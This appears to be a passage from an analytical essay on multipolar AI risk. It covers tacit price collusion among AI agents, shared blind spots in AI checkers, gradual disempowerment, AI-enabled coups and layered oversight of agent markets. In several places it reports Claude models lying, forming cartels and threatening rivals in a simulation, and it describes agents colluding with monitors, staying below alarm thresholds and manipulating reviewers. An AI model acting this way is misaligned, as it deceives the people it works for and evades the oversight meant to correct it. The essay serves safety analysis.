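Sellers can keep prices high without talking to one another. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10 and sell it to 100 customers, who each buy one unit per round from the cheapest seller. If all four charge 15, each sells 25 units and earns 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets every customer and earns 400. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, it earns nothing after that. Over ten rounds, it would earn 1,250 by keeping its price at 15 and 400 by undercutting. A seller that expects this response will keep its price high, even if it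 cares only about its own profit.

Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Drexler's conditions would predict this result, since there were few sellers, they made repeated decisions and they could see one another's prices. But ordinary markets often meet these conditions too. A market of AI services might therefore be less competitive than it looks, even without any agreement between sellers. An observer could predict the sellers' prices by treating them as one monopolist.

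The tendency also depends on training. Anderson describes a simulated vending-machine business in which Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Agents can also coordinate because they already share preferences. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2025) describes a game played by groups of language-model agents, in which a pair succeeded by choosing the same name. Each group settled on a convention without anyone imposing it. When the choice was between Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M, and when it was between Alice and Bob, all 40 settled on Alice. With F and J, 24 of 40 chose F, which could easily be chance. An agent might therefore often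 guess correctly what an unseen copy would choose, without exchanging messages with it.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Such similarity can prevent cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. In another experiment, agents that shared a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

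The agents behaved alike but did not act as one, since a single agent that wanted those jobs done would have submitted them in turn. Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and developers, but still expects them to be more alike than people would be.

### The same mistakes

Similar behavior is a particular problem when AI systems check one another's work. If five checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a design, the chance that all five miss the same fault depends on how much their blind spots overlap.

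| How the checkers fail | Faults that all five miss |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% of faults are invisible to all of them, and they miss others independently | About 1 in 100 |
| They have the same blind spots | 1 in 10 |

In the middle case, only a tenth of each checker's misses come from the shared blind spot, but the group misses about a thousand times as many faults as it would if the checkers were independent. Adding more checkers would hardly help, because none of them could detect the 1% of faults in the shared blind spot.

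The same pattern appears with real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI judges the same 1,000 or so items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

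With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people too.

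They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, if the employers had ranked people at random, and 75% if they had all used the same ranking. Some agreement between rankings may be correct, because some applicants are better suited to the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates is likely to be ranked low by the others too.

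Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a mixture of model families may do little good. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, if two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

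Those two correlations come from tests of 15 open-weight models, which used simple classifiers to read a model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. On this evidence, when a developer chooses a second checker, its accuracy matters more than who made it.

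The overlap also varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics test, while none of 130 graduate-level science questions was missed by all 52 models tested. Testing more models made it less likely that all of them would fail on the same question, but the result still shows that shared blind spots are more common in some subjects than in others.

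Drexler's method also needs variety among the systems that make proposals, and the evidence on whether they vary enough is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models' answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found an average similarity of 71–82% between different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this measure. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 80%.

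Some of the effect remains after this criticism, since pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models a similar request, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But the rest included many other comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither team gave the same requests to people, so nobody knows how much more varied human answers would have been.

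Developers may therefore be able to get more varied proposals fairly easily. Shared blind spots among critics are harder to deal with. Drexler's barriers to collusion don't remove them, because critics that have no memory and can't communicate may still all miss the same fault. Developers could estimate how often this happens by planting known faults and counting the ones that every critic misses. If the critics jointly miss 1% of faults, a test with 300 planted faults has a 95% chance of revealing at least one that they all miss. The test would cover only the kinds of fault that developers had thought to plant.

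## Is a world of many AI systems safer?

Supporters of a world with many AI systems expect the systems to check one another. They also expect such a world to prevent tyranny and to give defenders tools as good as their attackers'. Opponents reply that many systems could be disastrous for people even if none of them ever took over. Having many systems reduces some dangers and increases others.

### A world prepared for rogue agents

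Drexler argues that a world that already had superintelligent services could protect itself before the first dangerous agent appeared. The preparation would have four parts:

1. AI services compete in simulations, with one side designing attacks and the other designing defenses.
2. People build the defenses that win, and give them ample resources.
3. Surveillance establishes the most that any untrustworthy actor could physically do.
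4. Security services block threats up to that level.

The simulations can use generous assumptions about the attackers' technology while giving the defenders far more resources. For example, one could test whether a defender with a thousand times as many drones could stop an attacker whose drones never break down. A defense that passes such tests doesn't have to be cleverer than the attacker. A rogue system would also be surrounded by others of similar ability, since anyone who can build one such system can build more.

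Drexler thinks this is more realistic than having one AI take control of the world and run it according to human values. He doubts that anyone could define those values in a generally acceptable way or build a system that people would trust with the job. Other powers would also probably attack first to prevent the takeover.

Drexler's plan depends on services having a long head start over capable agents, and they don't seem to have one. The surveillance is also a problem, because an organization that could watch every factory and laboratory on Earth, and stop whatever it found threatening, would have much of the power of Bostrom's singleton. Drexler says crude security might require strict limits on what people can own, though better designs could be milder. He leaves open who would run the system.

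### Societies that check themselves

Altman made a simpler argument in an October 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Parekh quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Altman reasons that society is robust despite its flaws because many people collaborate and keep one another in check. He had worried that AI was heading toward one centralized mind, but now finds teams of agents more promising. Parekh made a similar argument in 2024, writing that in a world of billions of AIs, any one AI would be as unlikely to take over as any one human.

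A trillion AIs would be about 120 for every person alive. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from a similar scenario, in which people delegate their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said that by then the AIs would together be much more powerful than people and could clearly stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world, he said, would be an AI that didn't want it reversed.

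Checks and balances among people also rely on human limits. A politician who wants more power has to persuade other people to help, and they may refuse or demand something in return. An AI with enough computers can copy itself instead, and the copies may be much easier to persuade. A trillion AIs could keep one another in check and still treat people badly, as rival empires often treated the people they colonized. Altman seems to accept part of this. He told the podcast that containing and monitoring powerful models works only up to a point, after which people need to be confident that the models want humans to stay in control.

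Naam's main argument for a world of many AI systems, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026), is that concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. By contrast, he argues, the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants a single, supposedly perfect AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in a world of many systems, but notes that people also put up with harm from the printing press and the internet, which improved life overall.

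The historical evidence about tyranny is strong, but it doesn't show that every powerful technology becomes safer when more people have it. Rod Deyo, a reader, made this objection in a comment on Naam's essay by imagining a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That condition doesn't cover a person using a model to cause a catastrophe, or a group of models causing one together. He also says that competition among several developers of closed models is already much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. So a world could get some of the protection he wants without giving everyone access to the most capable models.

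Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more selective about what to spread. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc" (defensive or decentralized acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He thinks freedom does better where defense is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade.

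Although Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralization, his 2025 follow-up essay also supported building the means to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

### When one attacker is enough

Suppose a billion people can use a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, and each year one in 100 million of them tries. That makes ten attempts a year. If defenses stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 63%. To get the chance down to 1%, defenses would have to stop 99.99%. If only a million people had access and were equally likely to try, the chance would be about 0.1% even with defenses that stop 99%.

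Whether a world of many AI systems is safer depends a lot on whether people can recover from a successful attack. If ten thieves a year break into bank accounts, the banks can repay the customers and fix the flaw, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread to every continent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favor of having many AIs, lists the unchecked spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology among the dangers its argument has to address.

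Restricting access has drawbacks too, because the billion users include people who could design vaccines or detect an outbreak early. But a vaccine has to reach millions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Broad access makes people safer only if the defenders among the new users prevent more harm than the attackers cause, and the balance probably differs between biology and computer security.

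The argument for broad access is stronger in computer security. Naam calls broad access the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. In the interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman discussed serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. People had known that models were good at finding such flaws, but they hadn't used them to check everything. Altman expects many more discoveries and thinks people will use AI to redesign routers, operating systems and applications.

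Fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, so defenders may win in the long run. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees. But attackers can still exploit a flaw before users install the fix, as with the Firefox flaws.

A temporary lead for a few developers can help with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that after recent advances in cryptography, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. He warns that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. If everyone had been able to make the same discoveries on the same day, defenders would have had no warning. This is a good argument for some concentration, but it holds only if the leading companies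 tell defenders what they find instead of exploiting it.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that coalitions of AIs could stop one of them from dominating, but that the outcome depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberwarfare. If attack is much easier, the first AI to strike might disable its rivals before they can form a coalition.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

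The dangers discussed so far all involve a person or an AI that intends harm. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two other ways we could fail, one gradual and one sudden. He rejects the usual image of an AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In the gradual failure, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, people report 60% of them, and officials tell an AI system to reduce the number of reports. Better street lighting would prevent 100 burglaries and reduce reports from 600 to 540. A more tedious reporting form would prevent none, but if it lowered the reporting rate to 45%, reports would fall to 450, so the system chooses the form. Officials can notice this and change the target, but Christiano expects such corrections to become too complicated for people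 to make unaided. AI systems would then make the corrections too, by pursuing other measurable targets.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this is likely enough to worry about, though it calls none of its objections decisive. It points out that the story requires the gap between easy and hard goals to be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Human organizations already pursue bad targets, as when schools teach to a test, and they still function, if imperfectly. The experiments on reward-seeking in o3 give some reason to think training makes the problem worse, but they don't show that a whole society couldn't correct it.

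The sudden failure starts with behavior that spreads because it gains influence. Training might accidentally produce systems that behave well mainly because doing so gets them more use and resources. If such systems ran much of the economy, a war or natural disaster could make many of them stop cooperating at once, and people might be unable to recover. This failure requires many goal-directed systems, but they needn't share a goal or communicate. The gradual failure requires none of the four claims in the single-agent premise.

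Andrew Critch told a related story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies begin to use AI for management, and those that replace their managers entirely make decisions faster and outcompete the rest. The automated companies do best when they trade with one another, so mining, manufacturing and transport join into a "production web" that hardly needs people. Share prices rise, and board members can't tell whether the companies are still doing any good. The web eventually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and nobody can identify the company or the AI that caused it.

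*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might let this happen. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but that pressure disappears once AI can do their work.

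An invented country shows how this could develop. It taxes wages and profits at the same rate.

| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| Household spending | 700 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Household spending as a share of output | 70% | 45% | 10% |
| Wages as a share of taxed income | 60% | 20% | 1% |

1. A furniture company lets AI handle its design, purchasing and pricing. Its costs fall, and its competitors either copy it or close.
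2. By year 10, more than half of all output goes to companies and the government. Making parts for data centers pays better than making chairs, so investment moves there.
3. The government now gets most of its revenue from automated companies. A general strike would cost it little. When households and data centers compete for electricity, ministers have a financial reason to favor the data centers.
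4. AI systems write most of the news and most of the government's policy advice. People still vote, but the companies and ministries that run these systems influence what voters hear.
5. By year 20, households spend more than ever, mostly from benefits and dividends, but companies can outbid them for land and power. A party that promises to restrict the companies loses support when they threaten to move abroad.

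Everyone in this country might feel well off for twenty years, but they would be in danger because their comfort would depend on institutions that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments often have less reason to listen to their citizens.

The fourth step is the weakest, because voting might be enough. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence, though they live among workers who expect to become pensioners. People could also ask their own AI systems to warn them and suggest remedies. But a warning wouldn't solve the coordination problem. If only one country slowed its companies, it would fall behind the others, so people would have to agree on limits while they still had the power to enforce them.

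### Obedient services and a few owners

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can be dangerous if the owner wants to do harm. Drexler lists such deliberate misuse among the risks of AI services. He also lists services that please the people they harm, such as addictive games, and suspects that society may find this problem intractable because the victims welcome the product.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most serious kind of deliberate harm, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Obedient AI systems could replace these people. The paper describes three ways this could lead to a coup. Leaders could openly make military and government AI loyal to themselves, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people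 could have sole access to the most capable AI.

These scenarios require a decisive lead over the rest of the country, and perhaps lasting control, but the goals are those of people rather than AI systems. Solving the alignment problem wouldn't prevent them, and AI systems that reliably obey could make them easier to carry out.

If several developers had similar models, there would be less danger from one group having sole access, since others could use their own models to resist. This wouldn't stop a president from replacing an army with loyal machines. It also gives little protection against secret loyalties built into a model if every ministry buys that model, because one hidden instruction could affect them all. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* (2026) reports that Altman worries about a few powerful companies dominating AI. OpenAI, which he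 runs, is one of the few companies that could do this.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for hidden loyalties, setting rules against AI that helps with coups, and giving several institutions access to powerful capabilities. A legislature, a court and rival companies could have the same capabilities as the government without everyone having them. This would give up some of the openness that Naam wants but avoid much of the misuse risk in the pandemic example.

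### When agents deal with one another

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways that groups of AI agents can fail into three types:

- Miscoordination: agents want the same result but fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents want different things and end up harming one another or other people.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another.

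Two fleets of rescue drones might miscoordinate after a flood. Both are designed to find everyone, but each assumes the other is searching the north bank. Better communication would probably solve this.

The ability to make credible commitments may not prevent conflict between AI agents. It could help by making their promises credible, but it also makes their threats credible. Suppose two companies' agents are negotiating over a patent, and either could file a lawsuit that would cost each side 10 million dollars. An agent that can irrevocably commit to suing unless it gets its way has an advantage, because the other side does better by giving in. But if both agents commit before hearing from each other, they both sue.

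Training agents to find agreements with strangers may reduce conflict, but the same skill could help a group of sellers fix prices or a monitor collude with the agent it monitors. People would want agents to cooperate in some settings and refuse in others, so the agents would have to tell these settings apart.

Hammond and colleagues also describe conditions that make these failures more likely, such as competition that rewards aggressive agents and networks that spread a failure quickly. Automated trading has already produced fast failures of this kind. On May 6, 2010, it helped push the main American share index down about 9% before prices largely recovered, all in roughly half an hour. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades afterward, but many actions by AI agents would be harder to undo.

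### Four layers of defense

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defenses for a world in which general capability appears in a network of AI systems. They combine the layers because they expect every measure to fail sometimes.

| Layer | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Separating agent markets from the real economy; tying each agent to a legal owner | Agents are useful only if their work can leave the market |
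| Agent safety | Testing every agent before it enters; reliable off switches | Safer agents may be slower and more expensive |
| Monitoring | Watching transactions for collusion or sudden jumps in ability | Agents may learn to stay just below the limits |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on monopolies | Someone could capture the central authorities |

In the first layer, agents would trade inside a controlled market, and people or software would inspect anything that went in or out. The market would halt automatically if activity became erratic, as stock exchanges do. Agents would also pay for harm they caused others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the extra text would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

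Agents might also have to leave a deposit before taking on a risky job, and lose it if caught cheating. Suppose overseers catch 20% of cheats, and an agent's owner could gain $1,000 by cheating and would keep that money even if caught. The deposit must then exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Deposits could work for fraud, but none would be large enough for a pandemic.

Tomašev and colleagues call the weakness of the first layer the "leakage problem". An accounting agent has to send real invoices, and a research agent has to get its drug tested, so every useful connection is also a way for harm to escape. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve consequential actions. If agents proposed a million such actions a day and a person needed two minutes to check each one, the market would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. Checking only 1% would take about 42 people, but something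 would have to select the right 1%. A capable system might also manipulate the reviewers or flood them with requests.

Developers would also have to put these walls around agents that people already use in the real economy, such as the personal agents Dots and Muse. Separating these agents completely is no longer realistic, but inspecting their riskier actions might be.

In the second layer, customers might choose a cheap agent over a safe one, because they often can't tell how safe either is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let sellers charge more. In the third, they suggest that overseers keep their alarm thresholds secret and change them often, as financial auditors keep some of their checks secret. In the fourth, they compare a group of agents to a corporation, which can be liable even when no single employee is to blame.

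The central authorities in the fourth layer, which run the register of agents and decide when to halt the market, might be the hardest to protect. A powerful company, a government or the network itself could take them over and turn off the defenses or use them as weapons. A plan for governing many systems therefore brings back a smaller version of the single-agent worry, that one actor could control all the systems by controlling the center.

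The plan also assumes that the layers mostly fail for different reasons. If agents, monitors and the AI judges that settle disputes all run on similar models, their shared blind spots could let the same fault through every layer.

Even so, Tomašev and colleagues think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see and regulate transactions more easily than reasoning inside a model. This seems right for actions that leave a record, such as payments, but it is less convincing for tacit coordination, since agents can match one another's prices without sending any suspicious messages.

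### Aligning a system or governing a network

If one system will matter more than all others, safety researchers should focus on its goals and whether anyone can verify them. They would study its reasoning, test it before release and try to prevent mistakes that nobody could correct later. In a world of many systems, they would also have to study markets, institutions and the ways agents influence one another. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* reports growing support for preparing for a world of many systems, though it says a single dominant system remains entirely possible because computing power is concentrated.

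Having many AI systems makes it harder to understand and test each one. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system when there are fewer systems and more human labor goes into each. If 1,000 researchers can test models, two important models would get 500 researchers each, while 200 would get five each. Shared methods and AI assistance would help, but there would still be more to check with many models.

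The two risks also call for different regulation. To guard against one dangerous system, a government can inspect the few companies able to build it, restrict access to chips and protect the model's weights from theft. Managing the risks of a network requires rules on liability, identity and competition that cover thousands of companies. These aims sometimes conflict. Merging the leading laboratories would make inspection easier but concentrate power, and banning powerful open-weight models would reduce misuse but strengthen the companies that remain.

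OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on capability combines the two approaches. According to Constantin, the company wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This limit would apply to individual models, but it also fits Altman's preference for many AIs that are only slightly superhuman. Without some limit, competition would give developers a reason to make each of the trillion AIs much more intelligent than that.

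In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that rely on restricting access to powerful AI models. They say such restrictions would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society dependent on a few systems that could fail. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They also argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it.

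They also argue that many defenses belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to check whether the user is a salesperson or a thief. An email provider can see that the same message went to a million people with a suspicious link and block it, whichever model wrote it. The argument is strong when a harm involves many steps, because each step gives someone a chance to intervene. These defenses would also still work after someone released a new open-weight model.

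Resilience works less well against an engineered virus, which could kill millions of people before even a good response took effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to have decades to adapt. The rapid spread of Codex suggests that the institutions that have to build this resilience may have less time than that, although programming is easier to change than medicine or government.
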